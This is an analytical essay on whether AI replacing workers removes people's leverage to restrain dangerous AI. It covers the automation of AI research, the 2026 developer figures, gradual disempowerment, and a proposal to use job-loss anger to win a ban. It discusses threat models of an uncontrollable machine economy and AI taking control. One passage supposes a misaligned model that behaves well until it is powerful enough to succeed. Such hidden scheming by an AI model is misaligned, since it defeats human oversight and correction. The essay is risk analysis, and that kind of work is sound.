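An assistant that doubled an accountant's output would be remarkable but still a poor substitute for the agents. An assistant that more than tripled output would be a close substitute, but a firm with stable sales would then need only twelve accountants. Tools good enough to compete with agents might therefore preserve human control without saving most of the jobs. Workers would do better if cheaper accounting greatly increased demand for it.

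The gap will probably widen as AI gets cheaper. If the price of the agent system fell from $800,000 to $100,000, the firm would spend $500,000 a year including its four checkers, and an assistant would have to make each accountant about eight times as productive to match that cost. Assistants would get cheaper too, but they already make up less than 1% of the cost of an accountant who uses one. Almost all of the rest is salary, which better software doesn't reduce.

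The comparison with solar panels fails here because assistants and agents can run on the same models, so progress on one usually helps the other. Coal-fired power stations did not benefit from the improvements that made panels cheaper with experience. Drago hopes that assistants will improve faster, because individuals outnumber companies and give quicker feedback. That might help for some years. But Drago warns that people can buy these tools only while they have money to spend, and concedes that assistants may not stay competitive at every task.

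Assistants come closest to matching agents today, because agents still make too many mistakes to work alone. Barnett and colleagues agree that AI will mostly help workers in the short run. Their criterion therefore implies that restraint is easiest now and will become harder, which is an odd basis for the view that people have never had a choice.

A supervised system is a closer substitute for a fully autonomous agent than an assistant is. The freight firm's supervised system already delivers nine tenths of the saving on accountants' pay, so a rule that required human checks and limited what agents could do would cost the firm relatively little. Such a rule would be much easier to defend against commercial pressure than one that kept all forty accountants employed. By the founders' own reasoning, a society might fail to stop the replacement of workers and still restrain the most dangerous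 kind of AI, at least in industries where people can check the work quickly enough.

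## Whether AI would automate AI research before other work

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. If developers achieve this before AI can do most other work, a dangerous model could appear while a freight firm still employs all forty of its accountants. Replacing workers across the economy would then not be necessary for dangerous AI to emerge. A rule that made those accountants check the firm's AI agents would not cover the agents that a frontier developer uses for its own research. If ordinary jobs are automated first, people would see the labour market change for years before AI research sped up, and savings on wages could pay for the faster research.

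Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in March 2025, a month before they co-founded Mechanize, that AI will automate ordinary jobs before AI research. Their essay for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, disputes the popular view that AI will change the economy mainly by speeding up science. They attribute versions of this view to Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

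### The argument for ordinary jobs first

Labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 percentage points of this to private research and development (R&D), and Erdil and Barnett add 0.2 points for public R&D. Together, private and public R&D account for about 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

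Output also responds much more to labour in general than to R&D. Erdil and Barnett put the elasticity of American output with respect to labour at about 0.6, probably five times the elasticity for R&D. On those figures, doubling labour would raise output by about 52%, while doubling R&D would raise it by 9%. They acknowledge that an influential paper by Bloom and colleagues implies a higher elasticity for R&D, about 0.3. Doubling R&D would then raise output by 23%, still less than half the gain from doubling labour.

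These numbers support the claim about economic value in the essay's title, but they are weak evidence of which jobs AI will take over first. AI researchers are a tiny part of the workforce, and a developer could automate their work early even if automating accounting would earn it more money.

Erdil and Barnett separately argue in the essay that by the time AI can do everything a researcher does, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine. An American government database of occupations lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and they judged that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six, such as writing articles and grant applications. Only one of the five most important tasks is among those six. The other four include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. Erdil and Barnett also had the language model GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 research occupations,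 and the result was a similar mixture.

Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, though, because AI researchers run their experiments on computers and don't have to prepare tissue samples. They do need to operate complicated software, coordinate with colleagues and keep a project going for months, but so do a freight firm's accountants. Erdil and Barnett's argument therefore suggests that AI will master AI research and difficult office work at roughly the same time. It gives no reason to expect AI to replace nurses and plumbers before AI researchers.

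### How a shortage of experiments could end the acceleration

AI research may matter more than its size suggests, mainly because of a feedback loop. AI systems that do research find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more of these systems, which find still better algorithms. This could produce a software-only acceleration, in which AI improves ever faster without new chips. In earlier work, Erdil and Barnett estimated that such a loop is about as likely as not to sustain itself if research needs only researchers' effort. But they think research also needs experiments, which use a lot of computing power.

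How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers and experiments. Suppose that experimental compute stays fixed, that researchers and experiments are equally important at the start, and that there are N times as many AI researchers as at the start. If N rises by 1%, total research effort rises by w%, where

w = 1/(1 + N^((1 − σ)/σ))

Let r be the return to research, meaning the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort needed to sustain it. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, r is 1. A 1% improvement in software lets the same chips run 1% more researchers, which adds w% to research effort. Ideas also get harder to find as software improves, so progress accelerates only as long as

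r × w > 1

The table shows r × w with r at 3, a generous assumption.

| Software efficiency compared with the start | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 times | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.50 |
| 10 times | 0.81 | 1.31 | 1.50 |
| 100 times | 0.37 | 1.12 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 times | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.50 |

Erdil and Barnett take σ = 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, the acceleration ends after about a fivefold improvement, consistent with their statement that it would end before software became ten times as efficient. For any σ below one, w eventually falls towards zero because more and more AI researchers are waiting for the same chips.

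However, the acceleration can last a long time. With σ at 0.9, it continues until software is about 500 times as efficient, so its eventual end is no reason to feel safe. The return to research, r, matters just as much. If r is 1 instead of 3, every column starts at 0.5 and no acceleration begins.

Manufacturing may also be a bad model for AI research, and Erdil and Barnett say they know of no good estimate of σ for AI research. The calculation treats better software only as a way to run more researchers. Cleverer researchers might also design experiments that need less compute, so compute would limit progress less.

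Erdil and Barnett add that programming libraries, coding tools and laboratory machines have already automated parts of research without causing an explosion of discoveries. Critics answered that AI coding tools had only recently become good and that many organisations had yet to adopt them. This answer was reasonable in early 2025, and it can now be checked against figures that developers published in 2026.

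### Why developers might start with their own work

Critics of the essay gave several reasons to expect frontier developers to automate their own research early. One is that the first AI systems able to do a whole job may be expensive to run, so it would make sense to use them where people are paid most. Suppose an AI researcher costs $1 million a year and an accountant $100,000, and the same system can replace either. If its price falls 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for a given level of performance, it becomes cheaper than the researcher about 11 months before it becomes cheaper than the accountant. Pay alone would therefore give AI research a fairly short lead.

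AI research could be automated earlier than other work because developers can tolerate more mistakes in it. If an AI system proposes a hundred changes to an algorithm and only one works, the developer keeps that one and has lost some computing time. A freight firm whose accounting system sends one payment in a hundred to the wrong supplier has a serious problem. AI research is also lightly regulated, and developers understand the work, own the relevant code and have detailed records of past projects on which to train AI systems.

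Other critics thought the essay addressed the wrong question. A government competing with a rival might care less about economic growth than about AI, chip design, cyberattacks and weapons, and would want to automate research in those fields first. The essay also leaves out a second feedback loop, in which AI improves chip design and so relieves the shortage of compute.

Barnett replied to some of the critics that the essay's claim was about how much output would rise if AI automated each kind of work. He wrote that valuing R&D below broad automation doesn't imply that technological progress matters less, because progress also depends on infrastructure, tools and the many people who put inventions to use. This is a fair defence of the essay's claim about value, but it doesn't answer the points about pay, mistakes and regulation, which concern timing.

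### What AI developers reported in 2026

Nearly all the evidence on AI R&D automation comes from companies with an interest in what it shows. *When AI Builds AI*, which came out of an expert workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes the available information as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases". The figures below are self-reported unless stated otherwise.

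Anthropic's are the most systematic. They use a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks involved in building a frontier model and rates how far AI automates each one:

| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, without changing how people work |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of it |
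| 3 | Does large parts of the task under close direction |
| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none of the areas that Anthropic measured had reached level 5. The company based its ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still gave the August figure on 17 October, so there seems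 to have been no newer one by then. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. This should make later figures easier to check.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months doesn't mean that research became 26% faster. Similarly, a rise in the share of code written by AI doesn't mean that coding sped up by the same amount. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released a preview of its programming tool Claude Code. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

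The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of Claude's code has become the bottleneck, or what Jones and Tonetti would call the weak link. If writing code took half an engineer's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would become only 1.8 times as fast.

That is close to Anthropic's assessment. In an August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). An earlier report, from February, relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of the February report, METR warned that such surveys are hard to calibrate. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate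 substantially before AI automated all of it.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but for now its agents need a lot of help. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI, and the success rates leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Researchers ran a record number of experiments in August, but they also had more compute, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed.

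OpenAI's spending on agents supports the critics' point about pay. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over a year of 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. The freight firm, by comparison, pays about $22,000 a year for each accountant its system replaces.

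There is no sign yet that automated research has sped up progress at the frontier of AI performance. According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. For models that could not reason at length before answering, it had risen by 6 points a year. The faster rate so began with reasoning models, well before Claude led any significant part of Anthropic's research.

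This evidence partly supports both sides. AI research seems to be ahead of most other work in automation, since Claude's role in Anthropic's research grew enormously while US payroll data showed no widespread job displacement. But developers may just have adopted their own tools sooner than their customers did, and other offices could catch up quickly. Erdil and Barnett were right to expect bottlenecks, since even a company whose model writes four fifths of its code does not think its research has doubled in speed.

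### How strong the feedback would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues calculate when improvements in AI would be enough to keep accelerating further improvements, with no growth in the number of human researchers or the amount of training compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of software progress > 1

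Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, so they set the return to research at 1. They estimate from data on the Epoch Capabilities Index that models gain about 6.5 points for each unit of software progress, defined as an increase of one in the natural logarithm of efficiency. The acceleration therefore sustains itself if each additional point adds at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet that threshold.

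Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect from Anthropic employees' own reports that Claude made them four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. If Claude had almost no effect on productivity at the start, their productivity grew by about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Growth of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Anthropic's August assessment gave a doubling of research speed as the upper limit. A doubling over those 16 points would be an increase of about 4% per point.

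The threshold is much less certain than this comparison makes it look. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite has software efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point. The 9% estimate would then be high enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but the 4% estimate would not. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

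The effect of each point is probably also rising, since a better model can take over tasks that earlier ones could not do at all. In a note on the paper (METR, 2026), two co-authors who work at METR call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also be confined to part of AI research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. Once it has picked those, progress depends on people again. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity. An agent may double that figure very quickly, but it cannot go above 100%.

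They also distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Narrow abilities could improve rapidly while broad ones lag behind, since code is much easier to grade than most office work. This would make it more likely that AI research is automated before other work. Cunningham and colleagues expect such an acceleration to appear first in software, mathematics and games. Such systems might be very good at hacking, as in Jones's example, but unable to run a freight firm's accounts department.

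### Programmers

Programming complicates the dispute because it is both an ordinary job and a large part of AI research. A bank may buy an AI model to save on programmers' wages, but an AI developer can use the same model to write code for its next training run. Coding makes up about 44% of Claude use through Anthropic's API, which mainly serves businesses, and 36% of use through its chatbot, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. In almost eight in ten of the business interactions, users handed a task to Claude instead of working on it with Claude.

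A frontier developer can sell labour-replacing automation and speed up its own research at the same time. The training environments that companies such as Mechanize build for programming serve both purposes, and revenue from the automation helps pay for chips. The fullest version of Cunningham and colleagues' model includes this economic loop, which is similar to the one in GATE. The extra chips relieve the shortage that would otherwise end a software-only acceleration.

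If programming is the link between the two routes, dangerous AI might require replacing many programmers but not accountants, drivers or nurses. Software is such a small part of the American economy that the labour market could look healthy for most of the time programmers were being replaced. However, programming skill alone would not automate AI research, because somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running, and OpenAI leaves that to people.

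How many other jobs AI would have to take over on the way to advanced AI depends largely on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments. If it is close to one, a developer could make a lot of progress with the chips it already has, and the income from programming tools might be enough. If it is nearer to 0.7, the developer would soon need far more chips, and to pay for them it would have to automate work in many more industries, such as accounting.

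## Whether people without economic value could still restrain AI

People could still decide to stop building more capable models, whichever jobs AI takes over first. Governments could close data centres, engineers could refuse to work on the next training run, and voters could elect politicians who promise to halt development. According to the leverage claim, these options exist largely because society needs human labour, and they would weaken as that need disappeared.

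### An economy without people

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe how lost jobs could end in extinction. They call this risk type 2b, the economic displacement of humans, and present it as a scenario to guard against rather than a forecast. Starting from the freight firm, it might unfold like this:

1. The firm replaces its accountants, then its dispatchers and drivers. Other firms do the same, and people have less money to spend.
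2. Somebody founds a freight company with no human staff at all. Critch and Krueger suggest that idealists might set up such autonomous corporations to make an industry more efficient or transparent.
3. Similar companies take over mining, oil drilling and forestry, and sell raw materials to automated factories. The freight companies now mostly carry goods from one machine-run firm to another.
4. Together, these firms become able to maintain and expand the economy without any human workers or customers.
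5. Their use of resources, or the waste they produce, makes the Earth uninhabitable for people.

Until automated firms can supply one another with everything they need, automation mainly harms people's incomes. Critch and Krueger consider an economy where machines do most of the trading and consuming bleak for many people, but not yet a threat to human survival. Even very poor people could still withhold work that the firms depend on. If only human mechanics can repair the trucks, for example, they can stop the freight companies, and soon afterwards the factories, by refusing to work.

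The danger to human survival begins when the machine economy can sustain and expand itself, because it then needs nothing that people could withhold. Critch and Krueger would call such an economy prepotent, meaning that it could transform the world at least as much as humanity has and humanity could not stop it. They credit Alan Turing with making this argument in 1951. People need clean air, fresh water and land to grow food, but the firms would have no commercial reason to preserve them. Human survival would depend on the leading firms coordinating to provide, or at least allow, something like welfare and environmental protection.

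This outcome could arise without anyone choosing it. The freight company's founder wanted cheap deliveries, and the mine's founder wanted cheap ore. If a regulator shut down one company, its competitors would take over its business. Since no one would have decided to deploy the machine economy as a whole, Critch and Krueger fear that no one would have coordinated the necessary safety measures.

AI that can only do office work would not be self-sufficient, because people would still have to mine copper, repair power lines and run chip factories. As long as people do any essential task, the workers who do it are one of Jones and Tonetti's weak links and could stop everything else. But most people could lose their leverage long before humanity as a whole does, because the remaining essential workers might be a few thousand well-paid technicians with no wish to stop anything, while millions of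 displaced accountants would have no labour to withhold.

### What workers can withhold

People influence governments and companies openly when they vote, strike or boycott a product. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a less visible influence may matter more. Governments and companies need people's work, so they have to keep the population reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

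Taxes are one example. Suppose each of the freight firm's forty accountants pays $25,000 a year in tax, or $1 million in total. The firm then replaces thirty-six of them and pays 21% tax on the $2.8 million it saves. If those thirty-six find no other work and each receive $15,000 a year in benefits, the government's position changes as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from accountants | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
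| Tax on the firm's savings | $0 | $588,000 |
| Benefits paid to accountants | $0 | $540,000 |
| What the government would lose if all forty refused to pay tax | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |

The accountants have lost nine tenths of the leverage they had over the government from being able to withhold their taxes, and the government can now withhold $540,000 in benefits from them.

However, the government keeps only $148,000 after paying the benefits, much less than before, so at this stage it has a financial reason to slow automation. That reason disappears only when AI has increased output enough, or the government has raised taxes on profits enough, for the new revenue to exceed the old. The loss of leverage would then be much more serious, because a government that restrained AI would reduce its own income.

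Governments also need people to carry out their orders. Soldiers and police officers come from the population they control, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that they can refuse to act against it. Suppose an unjust order needs the cooperation of 100 people, each of whom has a 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The order then has a 0.6% chance of succeeding. If automation reduces the number needed to ten, the chance rises to 60%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real officials copy one another and a government can replace those who refuse. But a fully automated army would have no soldiers who could refuse, and AI surveillance might let a government break up protests before they grew.

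### Who would be left in control

Rudolf Laine's December 2024 essay *Capital, AGI, and human ambition* is mainly about the power of people who own capital. A rich person who wants something difficult done today has to find talented people and persuade them to do it, and money is often not enough. If AI can do the work, the owner can buy more of it. Laine expects the wealth people hold at that point to largely determine who has power afterwards. People without money would find it much harder to rise through talent and effort, and governments would have less reason to care about them.

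*The Intelligence Curse*, by Laine and Drago, argues that a state funded by taxes on work has a selfish reason to build schools and hospitals, since healthy and educated people earn more. Rulers funded by oil only have to pay the army and a small elite, and Laine and Drago expect AI to give governments and companies a similar income.

Kulveit and colleagues make the same comparison, but suggest that the rulers and owners may gradually lose control too. A minister who relies on AI to draft a law, predict its effects and interpret existing laws may end up approving whatever the system proposes. A government that insisted on human decisions could fall behind rivals that did not.

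Culture would probably change as well. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it without any human followers. People who get their news, advice and companionship from AI may also stop wanting to restrain it. All of this could happen without an AI system seizing power or disobeying instructions.

Whether anyone could still stop dangerous AI depends on who stays in control. If a few owners and rulers do, they could still halt work on a model that might kill them too, though they might accept more risk than the public would because they would receive most of the gains. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, eventually nobody could halt such work. All these versions treat the loss of economic value as a cause of powerlessness, whereas Grace sees both as results of competing with more capable agents.

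### Living without wages

Mechanize argues in *Life after work* that people could live on income from capital and on government transfers. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose the economy produces 100 and workers receive 55. If full automation doubles output and wages fall to zero, a 27.5% tax on output would replace the lost wages. The owners of capital would keep 145, more than three times their previous 45.

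Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich in this way. They call this relative disempowerment, because AI systems would make a growing share of economic decisions even though nobody was poor. A comfortable income alone does not enable anyone to restrain AI. Shares might, since shareholders can vote on how a company behaves, but an accountant with a few Anthropic shares cannot outvote the company's founders.

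People would also need to keep their income. A share is a claim on future profits that has value only if courts uphold it and officials enforce the ruling. Governments have often seized the property of people who could not defend themselves. Transfers are even less secure. Kulveit and colleagues, like Leicht, argue that redistribution makes people depend on the state's goodwill just when the state has less need of them.

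This is a good reply to the idea that property makes people safe, but it does not show that people would lose their property. Rich owners rely on the same courts as small shareholders, so they have a reason to keep property law intact. How much this would protect small shareholders is uncertain, since states have seized the property of particular groups while leaving everyone else's alone.

### Votes, courts and oil money

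People without jobs can vote and bring cases to court. Pensioners do no paid work, yet in many democracies they receive large transfers and politicians compete for their support. If political rights do not depend on labour, voters could ban the training of more powerful models even after they had all become unemployable.

But pensioners live in societies that still need workers, and most workers have older relatives and expect to grow old themselves. It is hard to know how well pensioners would do in a country where everybody was retired.

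Somebody also has to carry out what voters decide. Suppose a parliament bans training runs above a certain size and a developer ignores the ban. Inspectors have to notice, a court has to order the data centre to close, and the police may have to cut off its power. People now do most of this work. If AI systems did it instead, the government might depend on the developer's own models to enforce the ban.

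Automation could also make enforcement more reliable. An official who might refuse an unjust order might also take a bribe to ignore a breach of the ban, which a well-designed monitoring system would not do. Votes could therefore still affect what an automated state does if elected representatives really controlled the systems that enforced the law. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that representatives would have that control, partly because people may need still more AI to understand what those systems are doing.

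The best objection to the oil analogy is that some resource-rich countries are healthy democracies. Norway discovered a large oil field in 1969 and has since saved much of the revenue in a public fund. Its government kept educating and caring for its citizens even when it no longer needed all of their taxes. This is good evidence that income from sources other than work does not always corrupt a state.

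However, Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, so its experience is reassuring mainly for countries that have strong institutions before AI replaces much labour. Norway also still needs teachers, nurses, officials and soldiers. So do the worst-governed oil states, whose rulers must at least keep their security forces loyal. Oil makes a government less dependent on taxpayers, but AI might end its dependence on soldiers and officials as well, which no country has yet experienced.

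### How 272 experts rated the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of expert opinion on these risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see others' ratings and reasons, and can then change their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

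The experts considered 24 risks, including the "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort". For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or similarly grave damage to rights or democracy. They did this once assuming that current practices continue and once assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

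The five risks with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Even with precautions, the experts gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, including 12% for dangerous capabilities and 11% each for power centralisation and for inequality and unemployment. Devaluation was in neither group of five. Since every risk scored above 5% with precautions, its figure must be between 5% and 10%.

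This ranking is weak evidence against the leverage claim. Only the 51 experts who claimed knowledge of devaluation rated its severity, and the definition covers AI's effect on art and culture as well as on economic systems that rely on human effort. One participant counted deaths in self-driving car crashes as devaluation, reasoning that the cars had devalued drivers' attention. A loss of political leverage could equally fall under power centralisation or the loss of human agency, which the survey listed separately. Saeri and colleagues themselves cite Kulveit and colleagues' argument when they discuss why some risks would persist despite precautions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, lists the substitution of human labour among the structural causes that guardrails on AI models may not be able to fix.

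The percentages are also weak evidence about the risk of extinction. Another participant pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a $100,000 salary for a year would count as a catastrophe, even in a flourishing society. Saeri and colleagues caution that AI risk specialists may be more worried than other experts and worse at estimating probabilities than skilled forecasters. The survey only covers the period to 2030, which may be too soon for a gradual loss of leverage to have its worst effects.

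### Whether leverage would run out in time

The leverage claim can explain why people fail to stop a dangerous model only if they lose their leverage before somebody builds it. American payrolls showed no widespread displacement by June 2026, so most workers there could still strike and pay taxes that their governments need. If developers automate AI research before most other work, a dangerous model could arrive while this is still true. People might then fail to stop it because they did not see the danger, could not agree or feared a foreign rival, which all have little to do with the value of their labour.

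The developers' own engineers could lose their leverage much sooner. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The staff used their power to restore him rather than to slow AI down, but a similar threat could probably halt a training run. Such a threat would be far less effective once AI systems could do most of the research without them. This part of the leverage claim requires that AI R&D be automated, but it doesn't require mass unemployment. The engineers who would lose leverage include some of the people best placed to notice that a model is dangerous.

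Other workers could also lose some leverage before they lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace. If students stop training as accountants because they expect low pay, the freight firm will eventually have to use AI whatever it costs, and a government that wanted to switch the system off would find few people able to take over its work. An expected fall in wages could therefore speed up automation, even though cheaper labour gives firms less reason to automate. Critch and Krueger describe a related risk, in which people who rely on machines become physically and mentally weaker and manage dangerous technology badly.

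Dependence on AI would make it costly to switch off existing systems, but a government could ban the training of more capable ones while letting firms keep the models they already use. Such a ban would be easier to enforce while officials, engineers and taxpayers are still hard to replace. Workers would therefore have their best chance of restraining AI before most of them lose their jobs, although many may see little reason to organise against it until job losses begin.

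## Whether job losses would lead to a ban first

If job losses finally make workers organise, they might also stop dangerous AI. In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) propose using anger at rapid job loss to win a lasting international ban on frontier AI research. They also count a temporary moratorium as a ban if it gives researchers time to make advanced AI safe. Labour-replacing automation would then lower the risk from AI instead of raising it, because people who lost their jobs, such as the freight firm's thirty-six former accountants, would help to stop the next training run.

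### Accidents and layoffs as warnings

Their proposal responds to an earlier one about AI accidents. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) sort the ways humanity might survive AI, including a ban that people accept and enforce. They worry that safety work makes such a ban less likely, because preventing small accidents keeps the public complacent. They suggest "accident leveraging", which means using an accident to win a ban. If an AI system shut down a region's hospitals, for example, campaigners would press for a law while people were still frightened.

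Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this would work. After a small accident, developers can call the fault a glitch and promise to fix it. After a very large one, it may be too late to act. There may also be no accident at all, since a misaligned model might behave well until it is powerful enough to succeed. They also object on moral grounds that the strategy makes serious accidents more likely. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never proposed causing or allowing accidents, only putting more effort into turning an accident into policy. Their reply mostly answers the moral objection but not the practical ones.

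Developers would find mass layoffs harder to explain away than a faulty model. A developer can repair the model, but it can't promise to stop replacing accountants if its product is meant to do that. Layoffs would also draw opposition from people who have never thought about AI safety, such as union members and the owners of small businesses that AI might bankrupt. Sterri and Skjelbred expect labour movements to coordinate across borders better than AI safety organisations, which have few members.

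### Why the shock would have to be fast

Suppose the freight firm dismissed three accountants a year for twelve years. Most would probably find other work, the government could offer the rest a retraining course, and some would blame themselves for not having learned to program. Sterri and Skjelbred fear that new jobs, small concessions and self-blame would together prevent a mass movement. If every freight firm dismissed its accountants in the same year, the accountants would know they had a common problem. Many might also see no point in retraining for a job that AI could take before they finished the course.

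So people who want a ban might, in the short run, have to support faster automation and oppose measures that make it less painful. Sterri and Skjelbred's examples include labour protections, taxes on the use of AI and a universal basic income. They write that "[w]orkers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". They think speeding up automation may be the right strategy for a considerable time, because businesses have been slow to adopt AI.

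Cappelen and colleagues point out that rapid automation could also make a ban harder, because firms that had come to depend on AI would fight its removal. They don't know whether this resistance would outweigh the stronger public support for a ban. The resistance matters less if the ban covers only the training of new models.

### The harm the strategy would do

Sterri and Skjelbred raise serious objections to their own plan, the first being that people would lose their livelihoods for an uncertain benefit. They reply that society already lets firms replace workers with machines if the firms follow basic procedures such as giving notice. People accept this largely because automation makes almost everyone richer in the long run. But the strategy aims to freeze the technology before it delivers most of those gains, which removes much of the justification. A firm that dismisses people to save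 money also differs morally from a campaigner who opposes their unemployment benefits to make them angrier.

Mass unemployment could also increase the risk of catastrophe. The number of skilled people willing to misuse AI might grow, and very few of them are needed to do great harm. If one unemployed graduate in a million tried to make a biological weapon with AI's help, ten million more unemployed graduates would mean ten more attempts. Economic collapse could bring to power authoritarian governments that might refuse to cooperate on a ban. International tension could make nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely.

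Sterri and Skjelbred answer that slowing automation would not necessarily be safer. If governments banned only the use of AI, developers could keep improving their models in private. When the ban failed, firms would adopt far more capable systems all at once, with less experience of how those systems behave. Unemployment would then rise faster than under gradual automation. This is a good argument against a ban that covers only use, but it doesn't show that anyone should speed up automation.

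The plan would also be hard to carry out, because workers would not trust allies who had helped to put them out of work. Sterri and Skjelbred conclude that one part of the AI safety community would have to speed up automation while another built the coalition against it. They leave open whether people could coordinate this in secret. The plan would fail if the public found out, and publishing it in a journal presumably makes secrecy harder.

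A more modest version avoids most of these problems. Campaigners could work with unions now and be ready to propose a ban if mass layoffs came, without doing anything to cause them. However, they would have no influence over how fast the layoffs came, or whether they came in time.

### Whether mass unemployment would come in time

Dangerous AI may arrive before mass unemployment does. Firms need years to reorganise their work around a new technology, but one sufficiently capable model is enough to create the danger. If AI automates AI research before most other work, the danger could arrive long before the job losses.

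Sterri and Skjelbred reply that frontier models are so expensive that developers must keep showing investors profitable products. They therefore expect rapid automation before any model threatens human survival. Anthropic's accounts support part of the funding claim behind this hopeful argument, since by 2026 revenue covered almost all of the company's operating expenses.

But AI products can be profitable without causing mass unemployment. Anthropic's sales grew enormously without widespread job losses, and as of October 2026 most AI-related layoffs were in the technology industry, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*.

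Future growth might not require mass unemployment either. On the assumptions used earlier, Anthropic would need $300 billion in annual revenue to justify its value at the offer price. If all of that came from replacing workers, at the freight firm's price of 22 cents per dollar of wages, AI would replace about $1.35 trillion in wages, or roughly 2% of the world's pay. Spread over several years, this loss could easily go unnoticed among ordinary job changes. Five developers with that much revenue would replace about 10%, which people would certainly notice, so the reply is stronger if several companies must earn this much before anyone builds a dangerous model.

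Sterri and Skjelbred also rely on investors being patient in one argument and impatient in another. When they warn against banning only the use of AI, they say investors could fund research while waiting for the ban to end. If investors are that patient, developers could reach dangerous AI before automating much. If they are not, a ban on use would cut off funding and slow research, so the ban would be safer than the two suggest.

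The funding claim further weakens the case for hastening automation, because firms that adopt AI sooner also pay developers sooner. The years in this table are invented, with the assumption that governments need two years to agree on a ban after mass anger begins.

| | Mass anger over jobs | Ban takes effect | Dangerous model without a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
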